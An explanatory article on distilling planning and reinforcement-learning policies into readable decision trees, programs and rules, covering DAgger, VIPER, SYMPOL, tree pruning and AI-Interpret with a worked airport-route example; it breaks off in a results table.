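# Compressing Planning Models into Concepts People Can Understand, and What Is Lost

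## What does it mean to compress a planner into concepts?

A planner is a system that chooses its actions for their later consequences. Chess engines, route finders and robots that learned their behaviour by trial and error are all planners. Many of them choose well for reasons that nobody can read. A single chess move may depend on thousands of simulated continuations, or on the arithmetic of a neural network with hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers. Compressing a planner into concepts means producing something much smaller that represents it, such as a decision tree, a flowchart or a few sentences, and that is built from concepts. A concept is a property of a situation, or of a sequence of situations, that a person can recognise and reason with, such as "the king has no escape square" or "the bridge is usually up at this hour".

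### The notation, on a small map

Most research on the subject describes planning problems as Markov decision processes, whose parts can be illustrated by a drive from home to an airport. One road from home reaches a drawbridge in 10 minutes, and another reaches a village in 15. Crossing the drawbridge to the airport takes 10 minutes when the bridge is down and 40 when it is up. The bridge is up half the time, and the driver finds out whether it is up only after committing to cross. From the village, a ring road reaches the airport in 15 minutes, and the road through the town centre takes 30. A 20-minute lane connects the drawbridge and the village.

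The state, s, is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which in this example is just the car's location. An action, a, is a choice of road. Each action is followed by a reward, equal to minus the number of minutes spent, and the return is the total reward over an episode, which is one trip. Many systems also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but this example does not. A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action for every state.

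For a given policy, V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards, and Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and then following the policy. A star marks the values for the best possible policy, so V\*(s) is the largest Q\*(s,a) among the actions available in s. The action regret, V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a), is the expected return lost by taking a instead of the best action in s, assuming every later action is optimal.

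| State | Action | Q\*(s,a) | V\*(s) | Action regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Road to the bridge | −35 | −30 | 5 |
| Home | Road to the village | −30 | −30 | 0 |
| Bridge | Cross | −25 | −25 | 0 |
| Bridge | Lane to the village | −35 | −25 | 10 |
| Village | Ring road | −15 | −15 | 0 |
| Village | Town centre | −30 | −15 | 15 |

Crossing the bridge takes 25 minutes on average, so the bridge route averages 35 minutes, compared with 30 for the village route. Real planners are rarely perfect, so researchers replace V* and Q* with the planner's own V and Q. The regret then measures how much is lost by taking a different action instead of the planner's, and it can be negative where the planner chose badly.

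### How planners arrive at a choice

A search program gets such numbers by looking ahead. It builds a tree that starts at the present state and branches for every action and every chance outcome, then works backwards from the ends, averaging over chance and taking the best action at each choice. The airport map is small enough to search completely, but chess is too large, so programs sample. Monte Carlo tree search, the method used by DeepMind's chess and Go program AlphaZero, repeats a short cycle many times. In each cycle, the program walks down the tree, favouring actions that have scored well or had few tries, then adds a new state at the bottom, estimates its value, and updates the averages of every action on the path. It then typically plays the action with the most visits once the cycles are finished. The search leaves behind a lopsided tree of visit counts and value estimates. In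 *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) note that end users find it hard to interpret a choice from those raw statistics.

A trained network can play chess well without building a search tree. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes networks trained to predict 15 billion action values (Q-values) computed by the search engine Stockfish 16. The largest, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against humans online, with no explicit search during play. BT4, a network from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero, also plays at that level from its policy network alone, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). Search can still help. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) reports that even one step of look-ahead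 with a value network picked better moves than a policy network did. But any information a network playing without search uses about later moves is in its weights and activations, so there is no tree to inspect.

### Why planning is harder to explain than classification

When a program labels a photograph "cat", the explanation lies somewhere in the photograph and the program's parameters. Nothing at home explains why the route planner takes the village road. The bridge road is the shorter first leg, and when the drawbridge is down, the whole bridge route takes 20 minutes, ten fewer than the village route. The planner chooses the village road because of a delay that might happen later on the bridge route, which the car then never uses. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the causes of such a decision can lie in the past or the future,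 so a list of features of the current state often leaves them out. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, add that people cannot work through most planning problems in their heads and that they judge a plan by their own picture of the world. A driver who has never heard of the drawbridge, for example, will think the village route is a mistake.

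In a sequence of choices, one error can also lead to another. This matters a great deal for distillation, the most common way of compressing a planner, in which researchers train a simpler model, the student, to imitate the choices of the complex planner, the teacher. Suppose the student learns from records of the route planner's trips. The records include home and the village but never the bridge, because the teacher never goes there. If the student wrongly takes the bridge road from home, it reaches the bridge with no example to imitate. It may well make a second error there and take the lane back to the village, in which case the trip takes 45 minutes.

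The loss has an exact accounting. Let the student drive for some number of steps and then hand over to the teacher. With no student steps the trip takes 30 minutes on average, with one step 35, with two steps 45. The increases, 5 and 10, are the action regrets of the two bad choices in the table. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, use this hand-over argument in a general proof. Writing J for expected return from the start, π for the student and s_t for the state the student reaches at step t, the result is

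J(π\*) − J(π) = Σ_t E[ V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, π(s_t)) ].

The sum runs over the states the student reaches, and a student that learned only from the teacher's trips may never have seen those states. Ross and Bagnell showed earlier that a student with error rate ε on the teacher's states can lose as much as T²ε over T steps, if the penalty at each step is between 0 and 1. With 100 steps and one error in a thousand, that is a loss of 10, compared with 0.1 if each error were isolated and lost only 1. If ε is instead the error rate on the student's own states, and no action regret exceeds u, the loss is at most uTε. Errors in copying the teacher therefore do less harm in tasks where the teacher can recover from any single wrong action with little loss. Training methods that collect the teacher's advice on the student's own states exploit this.

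Later work has narrowed the warning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that copying from records alone need not require more data as episodes get longer, provided that the training loss is suitable, the range of total reward is fixed, and the class of possible students contains the teacher and is not too complex. A readable student usually cannot meet the condition that the class contains the teacher, since a tree of ten questions will not in general reproduce a large network. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, varied the length of simulated walking tasks from 50 to 450 steps. Their students received only recent observations, while the teachers received the full state. Students that learned from records alone did markedly worse as the episodes got longer. Song and colleagues suggest that a student's inability to represent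 its teacher may be a more fundamental cause of compounding errors than a shortage of data. Their students lacked information rather than size, so applying this to small trees is an analogy, though a fairly close one.

### What a person may want to know

A person may want to predict what the route planner will do, know why it chose one route over another, or carry out its strategy without it. An explanation that serves one of these purposes can be useless for the others.

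To predict a planner's choices, people need only a list of them, such as village road, then ring road. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe the natural test: give people a state and an explanation, and count how often they name the planner's next action. They note that when a planner takes hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, a person who knows the next one still knows little about what the planner is working towards, so they propose asking about goals and sub-goals as well.

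People who ask "why?" nearly always have an alternative in mind, which researchers call a foil. If someone asks why a plan takes the village road rather than the bridge, the answer has to compare the two routes. The village road takes 30 minutes, while the bridge takes an average of 35 because of the drawbridge. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) note in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* that a plan shows how to reach a goal but not why its choices were made. They showed plans from three scenarios to 15 people and collected 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions. Of all the questions, 89.9% contrasted a particular decision with an alternative, and the most common kind (75 questions) asked why an action was in the plan rather than left out. The study was small and used planning problems the participants understood well. Krarup and colleagues also report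 that users in a project to automate drilling began with general questions about whether the planner's model was right, and asked about particular decisions once they trusted it.

To carry out a strategy, a person needs steps they can follow in the time available. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) turns a planner's strategy into flowcharts for this purpose. Even a readable description may be hard work to use. People found earlier descriptions tedious, so *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (2022) replaced them with step-by-step instructions. For the driver, the instruction might be "go by the bridge if it is up less than a third of the time, otherwise by the village". This is correct because both routes average 30 minutes when the bridge is up a third of the time, but the driver can follow the instruction without knowing where the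 threshold comes from.

### Explaining a finished planner, or building a readable one

An engineer can keep an opaque planner and explain it afterwards, or use a readable one from the start. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers and finds both approaches well represented. Among the papers that produce a readable policy, 54 learn it directly and 34 fit a readable approximation to an opaque policy.

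Distillation can be used to explain an opaque teacher or to replace it, and a disagreement between student and teacher means something different in each case. If the teacher still chooses the actions, the student is only an explanation of it, and every disagreement is a place where that explanation is misleading. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) stresses that such an explanation describes the approximation and not the original policy. If the student replaces the teacher, it is an exact description of the policy in use, and the main concern is how much return is lost. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) listed it as an open challenge to find the conditions under which a readable policy can match an opaque one, and to design readable models whose explanations capture the longer-term consequences of actions.

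### Vocabulary, fidelity and simulatability

Every description uses a vocabulary, the set of concepts or yes/no tests available for building it. In *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (2021), the vocabulary consists of feature detectors, tests that are true or false for a given state and action. The route planner's vocabulary might include "this road leads to the bridge" and "this is the shortest next leg". No combination of those two can express the driver's rule about the third, because neither concerns how often the bridge is up. The vocabulary therefore limits what an explanation can get right, whatever method assembles it. The user and planner must also share this vocabulary. The approach of Krarup and colleagues works only if both have the same names for the actions, the objects and their properties.

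Fidelity is how closely an explanation or a student model matches the planner. The simplest measure is action agreement, the share of states in which the student and the planner choose the same action. Other measures compare their returns or examine the network's internals.

Simulatability is how easily a person can work out the policy's next action from its description. The idea comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, where Lipton (2016) asks whether someone could take the input and the model and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton distinguishes the effort of working out one action from the effort of reading the whole model. A full decision tree with 20 yes/no questions on every path has more than a million endpoints, so no one could realistically read it all, even though any one decision takes only 20 answers. Lipton concludes that a deep tree can be less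 transparent than a compact neural network. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) measure the two kinds of effort separately, using the time a policy takes to compute an action as a proxy for the first and its size in bytes as a proxy for the second. They observe that the field has no agreed measure of interpretability.

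A highly faithful description of a planner is not necessarily readable. If the map is enlarged to a city of 5,000 junctions, and the best road depends on which of the week's 672 quarter-hours it is, a table of the planner's choice in every case has 3.36 million rows. The table is perfectly faithful, and anyone can look up a row, but nobody will learn from it how drawbridges affect the route.

The sentence "the planner keeps off the bridge" is false, though it is short, clear and consistent with the planner's trips to the airport. If the car starts at the bridge, the planner crosses, because that route takes an average of 25 minutes and going round by the village takes 35. If the bridge were up only a quarter of the time, the planner would take the bridge road from home, for an average of 27.5 minutes. A driver who trusted the sentence would choose a route that is slower on average in both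 cases.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the system's reasoning. It gives the example of a judge who relies on a convincing but unfaithful explanation of why a program expects a defendant to reoffend. In the experiments of *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), users' ratings of explanations did not predict whether the explanations helped them anticipate the model's behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem for language models, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and the proxies they use instead can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

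## How is a planner's policy copied into a decision tree?

A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions about the state that ends in an action. Each question usually compares one feature of the state with a threshold, such as "Is the ball more than 10 units to the left of the paddle?" The questions are the tree's internal nodes, and the actions are its leaves. Researchers often count both in a tree's size, so a tree with one question and two possible actions has three nodes.

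The standard way to build a tree from examples is CART, an algorithm from 1984. CART starts with a set of states, each labelled with the teacher's action, and tries every feature and threshold to find the question that best separates states with different labels. It then splits each of the two resulting groups in the same way, repeating until the groups are uniform or the tree reaches a size limit. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 1 − Σ_k p_k², where p_k is the share of the group's states in which the teacher takes action k. It is 0 when one action covers the whole group and 0.5 when two actions split it evenly. CART picks each question without evaluating the questions that could follow, so it can miss the best tree of a given size.

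The main methods for distilling a policy into a decision tree all use CART or a similar algorithm. They differ in which states they include in the training set and how much weight they give each state.

### From plain imitation to DAgger

In plain imitation, also known as behaviour cloning, researchers run the teacher, record each state it visits and the action it takes there, and fit a tree to the records. This takes little compute and is still in use, for example in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026). Its weakness, as the drive to the airport illustrated, is that the student can reach states that the teacher never visits.

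Recording more of the teacher's trips does not fix this, as Ross and colleagues found with two video games. In a kart-racing game, a student that copied a human driver fell off the track at about the same rate however many laps it learned from, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planner that could simulate the exact consequences of its actions, and it always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The student sometimes ended up right against an obstacle, where it had no example to follow, and stayed stuck.

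Ross and colleagues address this problem with an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". In the first round, the student simply imitates the teacher. In each later round, the current student acts, and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in every state the student reached. A new student then trains on these examples and all the earlier ones. If one student gets stuck against an obstacle, the next one trains on examples of how to get free. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the DAgger student no longer fell off the kart track.

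These students were simple linear models, but the advantage also holds for readable policies. Kohler and colleagues distilled about 40,000 small policies and also found plain imitation less efficient than DAgger. However, DAgger needs a teacher, such as a chess engine, that can supply its action in any state the student reaches, so a file of old games is not enough.

### Q-DAgger and VIPER: weighting states by what is at stake

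DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. A small tree cannot copy everything, so it matters which disagreements it avoids. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, pointed out that many teachers can supply more than their chosen action. A teacher with a Q-function also has an estimate of how good each alternative is. Their algorithm Q-DAgger uses this to give each state a weight,

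w(s) = V\*(s) − min_a Q\*(s,a),

where the star now marks the teacher's values. The weight is the action regret of the worst action available in the state. On the airport map it is 5 at home, 10 at the bridge and 15 at the village, so a mistake at the village counts three times as much as a mistake at home. States with very large weights are critical states, in which a wrong action costs much of the remaining return. When balancing a pole on a moving cart, for example, there are moments when one wrong push lets the pole fall, and all later reward is lost.

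The weight can overstate how much a mistake matters, because it is based on the worst possible choice. Suppose someone built another road from the village that took two hours to reach the airport. The weight of the village would rise from 15 to 105, even if no student would ever take that road and the likely mistake, driving through the town centre, still added only 15 minutes.

VIPER is the version of Q-DAgger for decision trees. It leaves CART as it is and changes the data instead:

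1. Run the current policy for M episodes and record the states it reaches. In the first round, the current policy is the teacher.
2. Label each of these states with the teacher's action and add them to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new training set from all the data, with each state's chance of selection proportional to w(s).
4. Fit a tree to the new training set with CART, and make it the current policy.
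5. After N rounds, keep the tree that performed best in validation.

For the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of 10 episodes. Some teachers have no Q-function and give only a probability for each action. For these, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability instead, so the weight reflects how much more probable the teacher's most likely action is than its least likely one.

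### What the guarantee covers

Bastani and colleagues proved a bound on how much return Q-DAgger's student can lose. Their Theorem 2.2, written here in terms of return, says that with probability at least 1 − δ, one of the N students π̂ satisfies

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ Tε_N + Õ(1),

provided that N is of the order of ℓ_max² T² log(1/δ). T is the number of steps in an episode, and ℓ_max is the largest possible weighted loss in any state. Õ(1) is an amount that does not grow with T, apart from logarithmic factors. The important term is ε_N. It is the average weighted loss of the best policy of the permitted kind, measured over all the states that the students visited during training. In words, the student loses at most the episode length times the weighted error that even the best readable policy would make, plus a small extra. The number of rounds the theorem asks for grows with the square of the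 episode length.

The proof starts from the identity in the hand-over argument, that the student's total loss is the sum of its action regrets in the states it reaches. The regret in each state s is zero if the student agrees with the teacher and at most w(s) if it does not. DAgger's analysis then shows that at least one student does nearly as well on the states it reaches as the best fixed policy does on the pooled states.

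The corresponding bound for DAgger is uTε_N, where ε_N is the unweighted error rate and u is the largest action regret in any state. This bound can be much looser than Q-DAgger's. For example, suppose a task has 100 steps and the worst possible error loses 100 in return. If the best student errs in 1% of states, and no action in those states loses more than 1, DAgger's bound is 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100, which gives no assurance, while Q-DAgger's is 100 × 0.01 = 1. If the errors fall in the critical states instead, Q-DAgger's bound is no better than DAgger's. Bastani and colleagues also constructed a task in which the student that agrees with the teacher more often earns a lower return.

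The theorem does not cover VIPER because it requires a training loss that is convex in the policy's parameters, and fitting a decision tree does not meet that condition. Convexity means, roughly, that training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Bastani and colleagues describe their use of CART as a heuristic, and the evidence that it works comes from experiments. Even for Q-DAgger, the bound guarantees little when no policy of the permitted kind can copy the teacher well, because ε_N is then large.

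### What VIPER's trees achieved

The 2018 experiments used small tasks. For Pong, the teacher was a neural network that played from the screen image and always won 21–0. The tree instead received a short list of numbers, such as the ball's position and speed. VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes that also won 21–0, while DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. On cart-pole, the pole-balancing task, three nodes were enough for a perfect score. A simulated running robot was harder. Its tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

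The main purpose of these trees was to prove claims about how a policy behaves. A tree divides the possible states into regions with a fixed action in each, so existing software can check a claim about all the states at once. Bastani and colleagues tested this on a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The tree had 31 nodes and a perfect score over 50 games, but the checker found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The researchers added a question at the top of the tree to handle this case, and the checker then proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle slightly also fixed the problem. For cart-pole, they proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, using a linear approximation of the physics.

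These proofs apply only to the student tree, not to the teacher network. The teacher network did not make the error that the checker found in the simplified Pong tree, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it made others.

VIPER's trees, which have up to about 1,000 nodes, are also better suited to systematic verification than to human reading, as Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) note in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*.

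In *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) criticise VIPER's weighting for favouring choices that earn reward. They argue that a tree meant to explain the teacher should match the teacher's choices. They report that the success rate of VIPER's explanations fell to about 40% on one task in the strategy game StarCraft II. Their alternative subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the student's action probabilities differ from the teacher's. In their experiments, this improved both consistency with the teacher and performance.

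The objection holds only when the tree is too small to copy the teacher fully. VIPER's loss is zero in every state where the tree and the teacher agree, so a perfect copy would also minimize it. When the tree cannot copy everything, VIPER gives up accuracy in states where mistakes do little harm. This is sensible if the tree will replace the teacher, but it is a drawback if the tree is meant to explain the teacher, because a user may ask about exactly those states.

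### Programs and rules instead of trees

Some policies are awkward to describe as a tree of threshold questions. Steering a car, for example, requires smooth adjustments that depend on the last few moments as well as the present one. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, therefore searched for short programs. The user first writes a sketch, a grammar that defines what kinds of program are allowed. For a car-racing simulator, the sketch allowed "if … then … else" statements that switch between PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard engineering formula that corrects an error based on its present size, its recent total and how fast it is changing.

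The search starts by training a neural network to drive, then finds a program that imitates it. It tries many programs with a similar structure, tunes their numbers, and keeps the one whose outputs are closest to the network's. Like DAgger, it keeps adding situations the program gets into, such as heading for a wall, and records what the network would do there. It stops when the program's return no longer improves.

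One resulting program controls acceleration using only two of the car's 29 sensors. If the car is almost exactly on the track's centre line, the program sets a target engine speed of 0.44 on the sensor's scale. Otherwise, the target is 0.40. The programs did not match the networks' performance, but they could complete a lap, drove more smoothly, and adapted better to tracks they had not trained on.

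Rules can also be shorter if the method takes advantage of ties. When two actions are equally good, the teacher still has to pick one, and a student that copies its picks may need extra questions to reproduce an arbitrary pattern. On the airport map, the two roads from home tie when the bridge is up a third of the time, so a description could use whichever is simpler to state. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea in a rule learner. In each state, the learner accepts any action whose probability under the teacher is at least 90% of the top action's.

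The clearest example is a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the top right corner and some mud near the middle. In most squares, going up and going right are equally good. An ordinary rule learner, given one of the two at random for each square, produced a patchwork of regions. The new learner produced two rules, which together say to go right until the last column, then go up. These rules don't account for the mud, so a second stage finds the squares where they choose a different action from the teacher and splits the rules that cover those squares. Five more rules restored the best possible performance.

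On one level of a Mario game, the first stage produced ten rules, mostly for jumping, which were not enough to finish the level. After refinement, the rules scored about as well as the teacher over 50 episodes, but they were harder to read. For example, one rule with two conditions led to a more specific rule with seven. Because the teacher plays during refinement, the method collects states where the rules would have gone wrong, but not the states those errors would have led to.

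### Pruning a tree after distillation

Another approach is to distil a large tree and then cut it down. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, started from trees with up to 1,024 leaves and compared three ways of pruning them. The first limits the tree's depth. The second turns a node into a leaf once nearly all the training states that reach it have the same action. The third runs the policy and removes the nodes it visits least often. After every cut, all three methods merge neighbouring leaves that have the same action, which makes the tree smaller without changing any of its choices.

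Removing nodes by visit count alone is risky, because a node that the policy rarely reaches may handle an emergency. The third method therefore measures the return after each removal and undoes the removal if the return has fallen too far. It removes nodes in batches to save time, and if it has to undo a batch, it splits the batch in half and tries each half. This method worked better than the other two in most of the tasks.

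Many trees could shrink considerably before their return collapsed. In a continuous-control version of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the return fell from 236.5 with 1,024 leaves to 206.4 with 32. The decline was not steady, and with 121 leaves the return was only 136.8. The standard deviations were between about 90 and 165, so small differences between these trees mean little. Pruning cannot restore performance lost in distillation. For a simulated two-legged walker, the tree scored 1,815 before any pruning, less than half of the teacher's 3,917. Ringer and Tokic measured interpretability by the number of leaves and did not test whether people understood the smaller trees better.

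### Should one train the readable policy directly?

All of these methods first train or build an opaque planner and then imitate it. Critics ask why the first step is necessary. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the general argument in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) draws on two of her points, that an explanation that cannot capture a model's full complexity may mislead its users and that a readable model does not always perform worse.

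A further reason applies to planners. The best small tree may not resemble the teacher at all, a problem that *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) calls the imitation gap. The airport map shows how this can happen. The teacher takes the village road from home, which is a good choice only for a driver who can follow the rest of the teacher's route. Suppose a small tree has no question that picks out the ring road, so it always sends drivers from the village through the town centre. With that tree, the trip takes 45 minutes by the village road but averages 35 by the bridge road, so the tree should choose the bridge road even though the teacher doesn't.

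Vos and Verwer tested whether this matters in practice by computing the best possible tree of a given size. They describe the task and the tree together as one optimisation problem. Its unknowns include the question at each node, the action at each leaf, and how often the policy takes each action in each state. The constraints make these frequencies consistent with the task's transition probabilities and the tree's choices, and a standard solver maximises the expected return. The solver also computes an upper limit on the expected return of any tree of that size. When the best tree found reaches that limit, it is provably optimal.

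They compared these trees with VIPER's on 13 small tasks, allowing at most seven questions per tree and two hours of computing. VIPER's teacher was an exactly optimal policy, so any shortfall came from the copying. The directly optimised trees scored higher on eight tasks, tied on three and scored lower on two. On the largest slippery-ice grid, direct optimisation scored 0.68 and VIPER scored 0.19, where 0 is random play and 1 is optimal. VIPER's tree used some of its few leaves on a part of the grid that the teacher often crossed but the tree itself hardly ever reached, and it fell into holes elsewhere. In eight of the 13 tasks, seven questions were enough to come close to the best policy of any size.

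Direct optimisation needs the complete transition probabilities of the task, while VIPER needs only a simulator. It also slows down as tasks grow. On tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, which has 2,424 states, VIPER scored 0.80 and direct optimisation only 0.43 after two hours. Xiong and colleagues reduced the computation by alternating between evaluating the current tree and solving a smaller problem to improve it, and they tested tasks of up to 7,958 states. Starting from a tree that Vos and Verwer's method had found in five minutes, their method beat a full hour of Vos and Verwer's on five of nine tasks, tied on one and did worse on three. All of these tasks have far fewer states than chess.

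SYMPOL, the method of Marton and colleagues, needs only a simulator. It trains a tree by the same trial-and-error process used to train neural networks. That process normally requires a policy that changes smoothly as its numbers change, but a small shift in a tree's threshold can switch the action. SYMPOL therefore uses the tree's sharp yes/no answers to choose actions, but treats them as smooth when calculating how to adjust the tree. The comparison below shows average returns on five control tasks, where higher is better. The distilled trees come from a form of DAgger, which performed about as well as VIPER for small trees in a separate test.

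| Task | SYMPOL | Distilled tree, depth 5 | Distilled tree, depth 8 | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −97 | −75 | −72 |
| Lunar Lander | −57 | −197 | −150 | 241 |
| Mountain car | 94 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −191 |

SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes, against 60 and 292 for the distilled ones. Direct training did clearly better on Lunar Lander and pendulum and made little difference on acrobot and mountain car. But on Lunar Lander, every small tree did far worse than the network. Ringer and Tokic's pruned tree with 32 leaves did much better on their version of that task. This suggests that distilling a large tree and then pruning it may work better than distilling a small tree from the start, but the evidence is weak because the two studies used different controls and teachers.

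Marton and colleagues also show how a readable policy can be useful. In a grid task with lava, their agent always reached the goal, but its tree showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava. When the researchers moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck.

Defenders of distillation reply that a strong teacher makes training easier. A learner without one must work out which of many actions led to a reward that came much later, while a student with a teacher gets a correct answer for every state. Verma and colleagues imitated a network for this reason, and found that they needed it to get a program that could complete a lap. Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with an older method that trains a tree without a teacher. After 200,000 episodes of cart-pole, the older method scored 104.3 out of 200, while VIPER's trees reached 200. The comparison counted the episodes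 used to train VIPER's teacher.

That result is weaker evidence now, since SYMPOL gets a perfect score on cart-pole with no teacher. But direct training is still difficult. Marton and colleagues explain that changing a question near the top of a tree can redirect every state below it, and they had to collect more and more experience per update to keep training stable. SYMPOL also uses an ordinary neural network to estimate values during training, though the finished policy does not include it. On present evidence, direct training is the better choice when the tree must be very small and the task is simple enough to solve this way, while a teacher is more useful when the task is large or a larger tree is acceptable.

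Training a decision tree directly, instead of copying an existing policy, is an option only for someone who wants a new policy. The tree may play well and be easy to read, but the owner of an existing chess engine can't use it to explain why the engine chose its last move, because the tree isn't a copy of the engine's policy.

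## How is a strategy made simple enough to follow?

A strategy that people are meant to follow has to fit on a page and use only questions they can answer, so a decision tree with hundreds of nodes is too large. In *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies*, Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder present AI-Interpret, a method for producing such strategies. VIPER needs a larger tree to copy more complicated behaviour, whereas AI-Interpret keeps the description short by leaving out behaviour that does not fit.

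### A planner that decides what to look up

The teacher in this research chooses which facts to check before anyone sets off. On the airport map, a driver might phone the bridge operator before leaving home. If the bridge is down, the bridge route takes 20 minutes, and if it is up, the driver can take the village route in 30. Knowing the bridge's position in advance cuts the average trip from 30 minutes to 25, so the call is worth making if it takes less than five minutes. Researchers call this kind of planner a metalevel policy. Its state is the information gathered so far, and its actions are to look something up or to stop. Its return is the expected value of the best plan it can then choose, minus a penalty for the look-ups.

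The researchers studied this with a game in which a monkey climbs a tree with 12 nodes. Three branches start at the ground. Each has one node on level 1 and one on level 2, then forks to two nodes on level 3, so there are six routes to the top. Every node hides a reward or a penalty, which the monkey collects if it passes through. Before the climb, the player can click on nodes to see what they hold, losing one point per click. There are more than 16 million ways to fill the 12 nodes, and the best next click depends on which nodes the player has opened and what they held. The researchers computed the best clicking policy exactly, by working backwards from finished rounds, and used it as the teacher.

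### How AI-Interpret finds a short rule

The vocabulary consists of yes/no tests about the current state and a possible click, such as "Is this node on the highest level among the hidden nodes?" and "Was the last reward a 48?" A rule combines these tests with "and", "or" and "not", and allows any click for which it is true. If it allows several clicks, the player picks one at random, and if it allows none, the player stops clicking and the monkey climbs.

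AI-Interpret searches for such a rule as follows:

1. Run the teacher, record each state and click, and replace each record with its list of yes/no answers.
2. Group similar lists into clusters, and discard any cluster with less than 2.5% of the records.
3. Score each cluster for how easy it is to describe. The score is the probability of the best rule for that cluster, given its records, multiplied by the cluster's share of all records.
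4. Find the most probable rule for the remaining records, once for each permitted depth.
5. Play 100,000 simulated rounds with each of these rules. Discard those that earn clearly less than the best one, and choose the rule with the fewest different tests from the rest.
6. If that rule earns a set fraction of the teacher's return, stop. Otherwise, drop the cluster with the lowest score and go back to step 4.

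Step 4 uses an earlier method called Logical Program Policies, or LPP. LPP treats the teacher's clicks as positive examples and clicks the teacher rates lower as negative ones, then fits a decision tree to them. Each path that ends in "yes" becomes a chain of tests joined by "and", and LPP joins the chains with "or". On its own, LPP has to fit every record, so a few odd clicks that the vocabulary cannot express may leave it with no rule.

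Formally, AI-Interpret looks for the rule f that solves

maximise I(f), subject to depth(f) ≤ d and J(π_f) ≥ α J(π).

Here I(f) is the number of recorded clicks the rule reproduces, J(π_f) is the rule's expected return and J(π) is the teacher's. The search is approximate because it removes one cluster at a time and never tries other combinations.

The user sets three main parameters. The depth d, which the researchers set to 5, limits how many tests a chain can contain. A lower limit makes rules easier to read but may make them less accurate. The researchers set α, the required fraction of the teacher's return, to 0.7. They set the tolerance, δ, to 0.025, so a longer rule replaces a shorter one only if its return is higher by at least 2.5% of the teacher's return. The same tolerance applies to the required return, so a rule could pass with 67.5% of the teacher's return.

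AI-Interpret's only protection against dropping something important is the return requirement. It drops the behaviour that is hardest to describe, regardless of how much harm mistakes would do, whereas VIPER gives up accuracy in states where mistakes do little harm. If the dropped clusters include the teacher's response to a rare emergency, the rule may handle that emergency badly with almost no effect on its average return.

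### Three tasks and their rules

The researchers applied AI-Interpret to three versions of the game, using 64 recorded rounds of the teacher's play for each. Every value listed for a level is equally likely.

| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Teacher's average score | Rule's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large rewards at the top | ±2, ±4 | ±4, ±8 | ±24, ±48 | 39.97 | 39.17 |
| Large rewards at the bottom | ±24, ±48 | ±4, ±8 | ±2, ±4 | 30.14 | 28.47 |
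| Equal rewards | ±5, ±10 | ±5, ±10 | ±5, ±10 | 9.33 | 7.03 |

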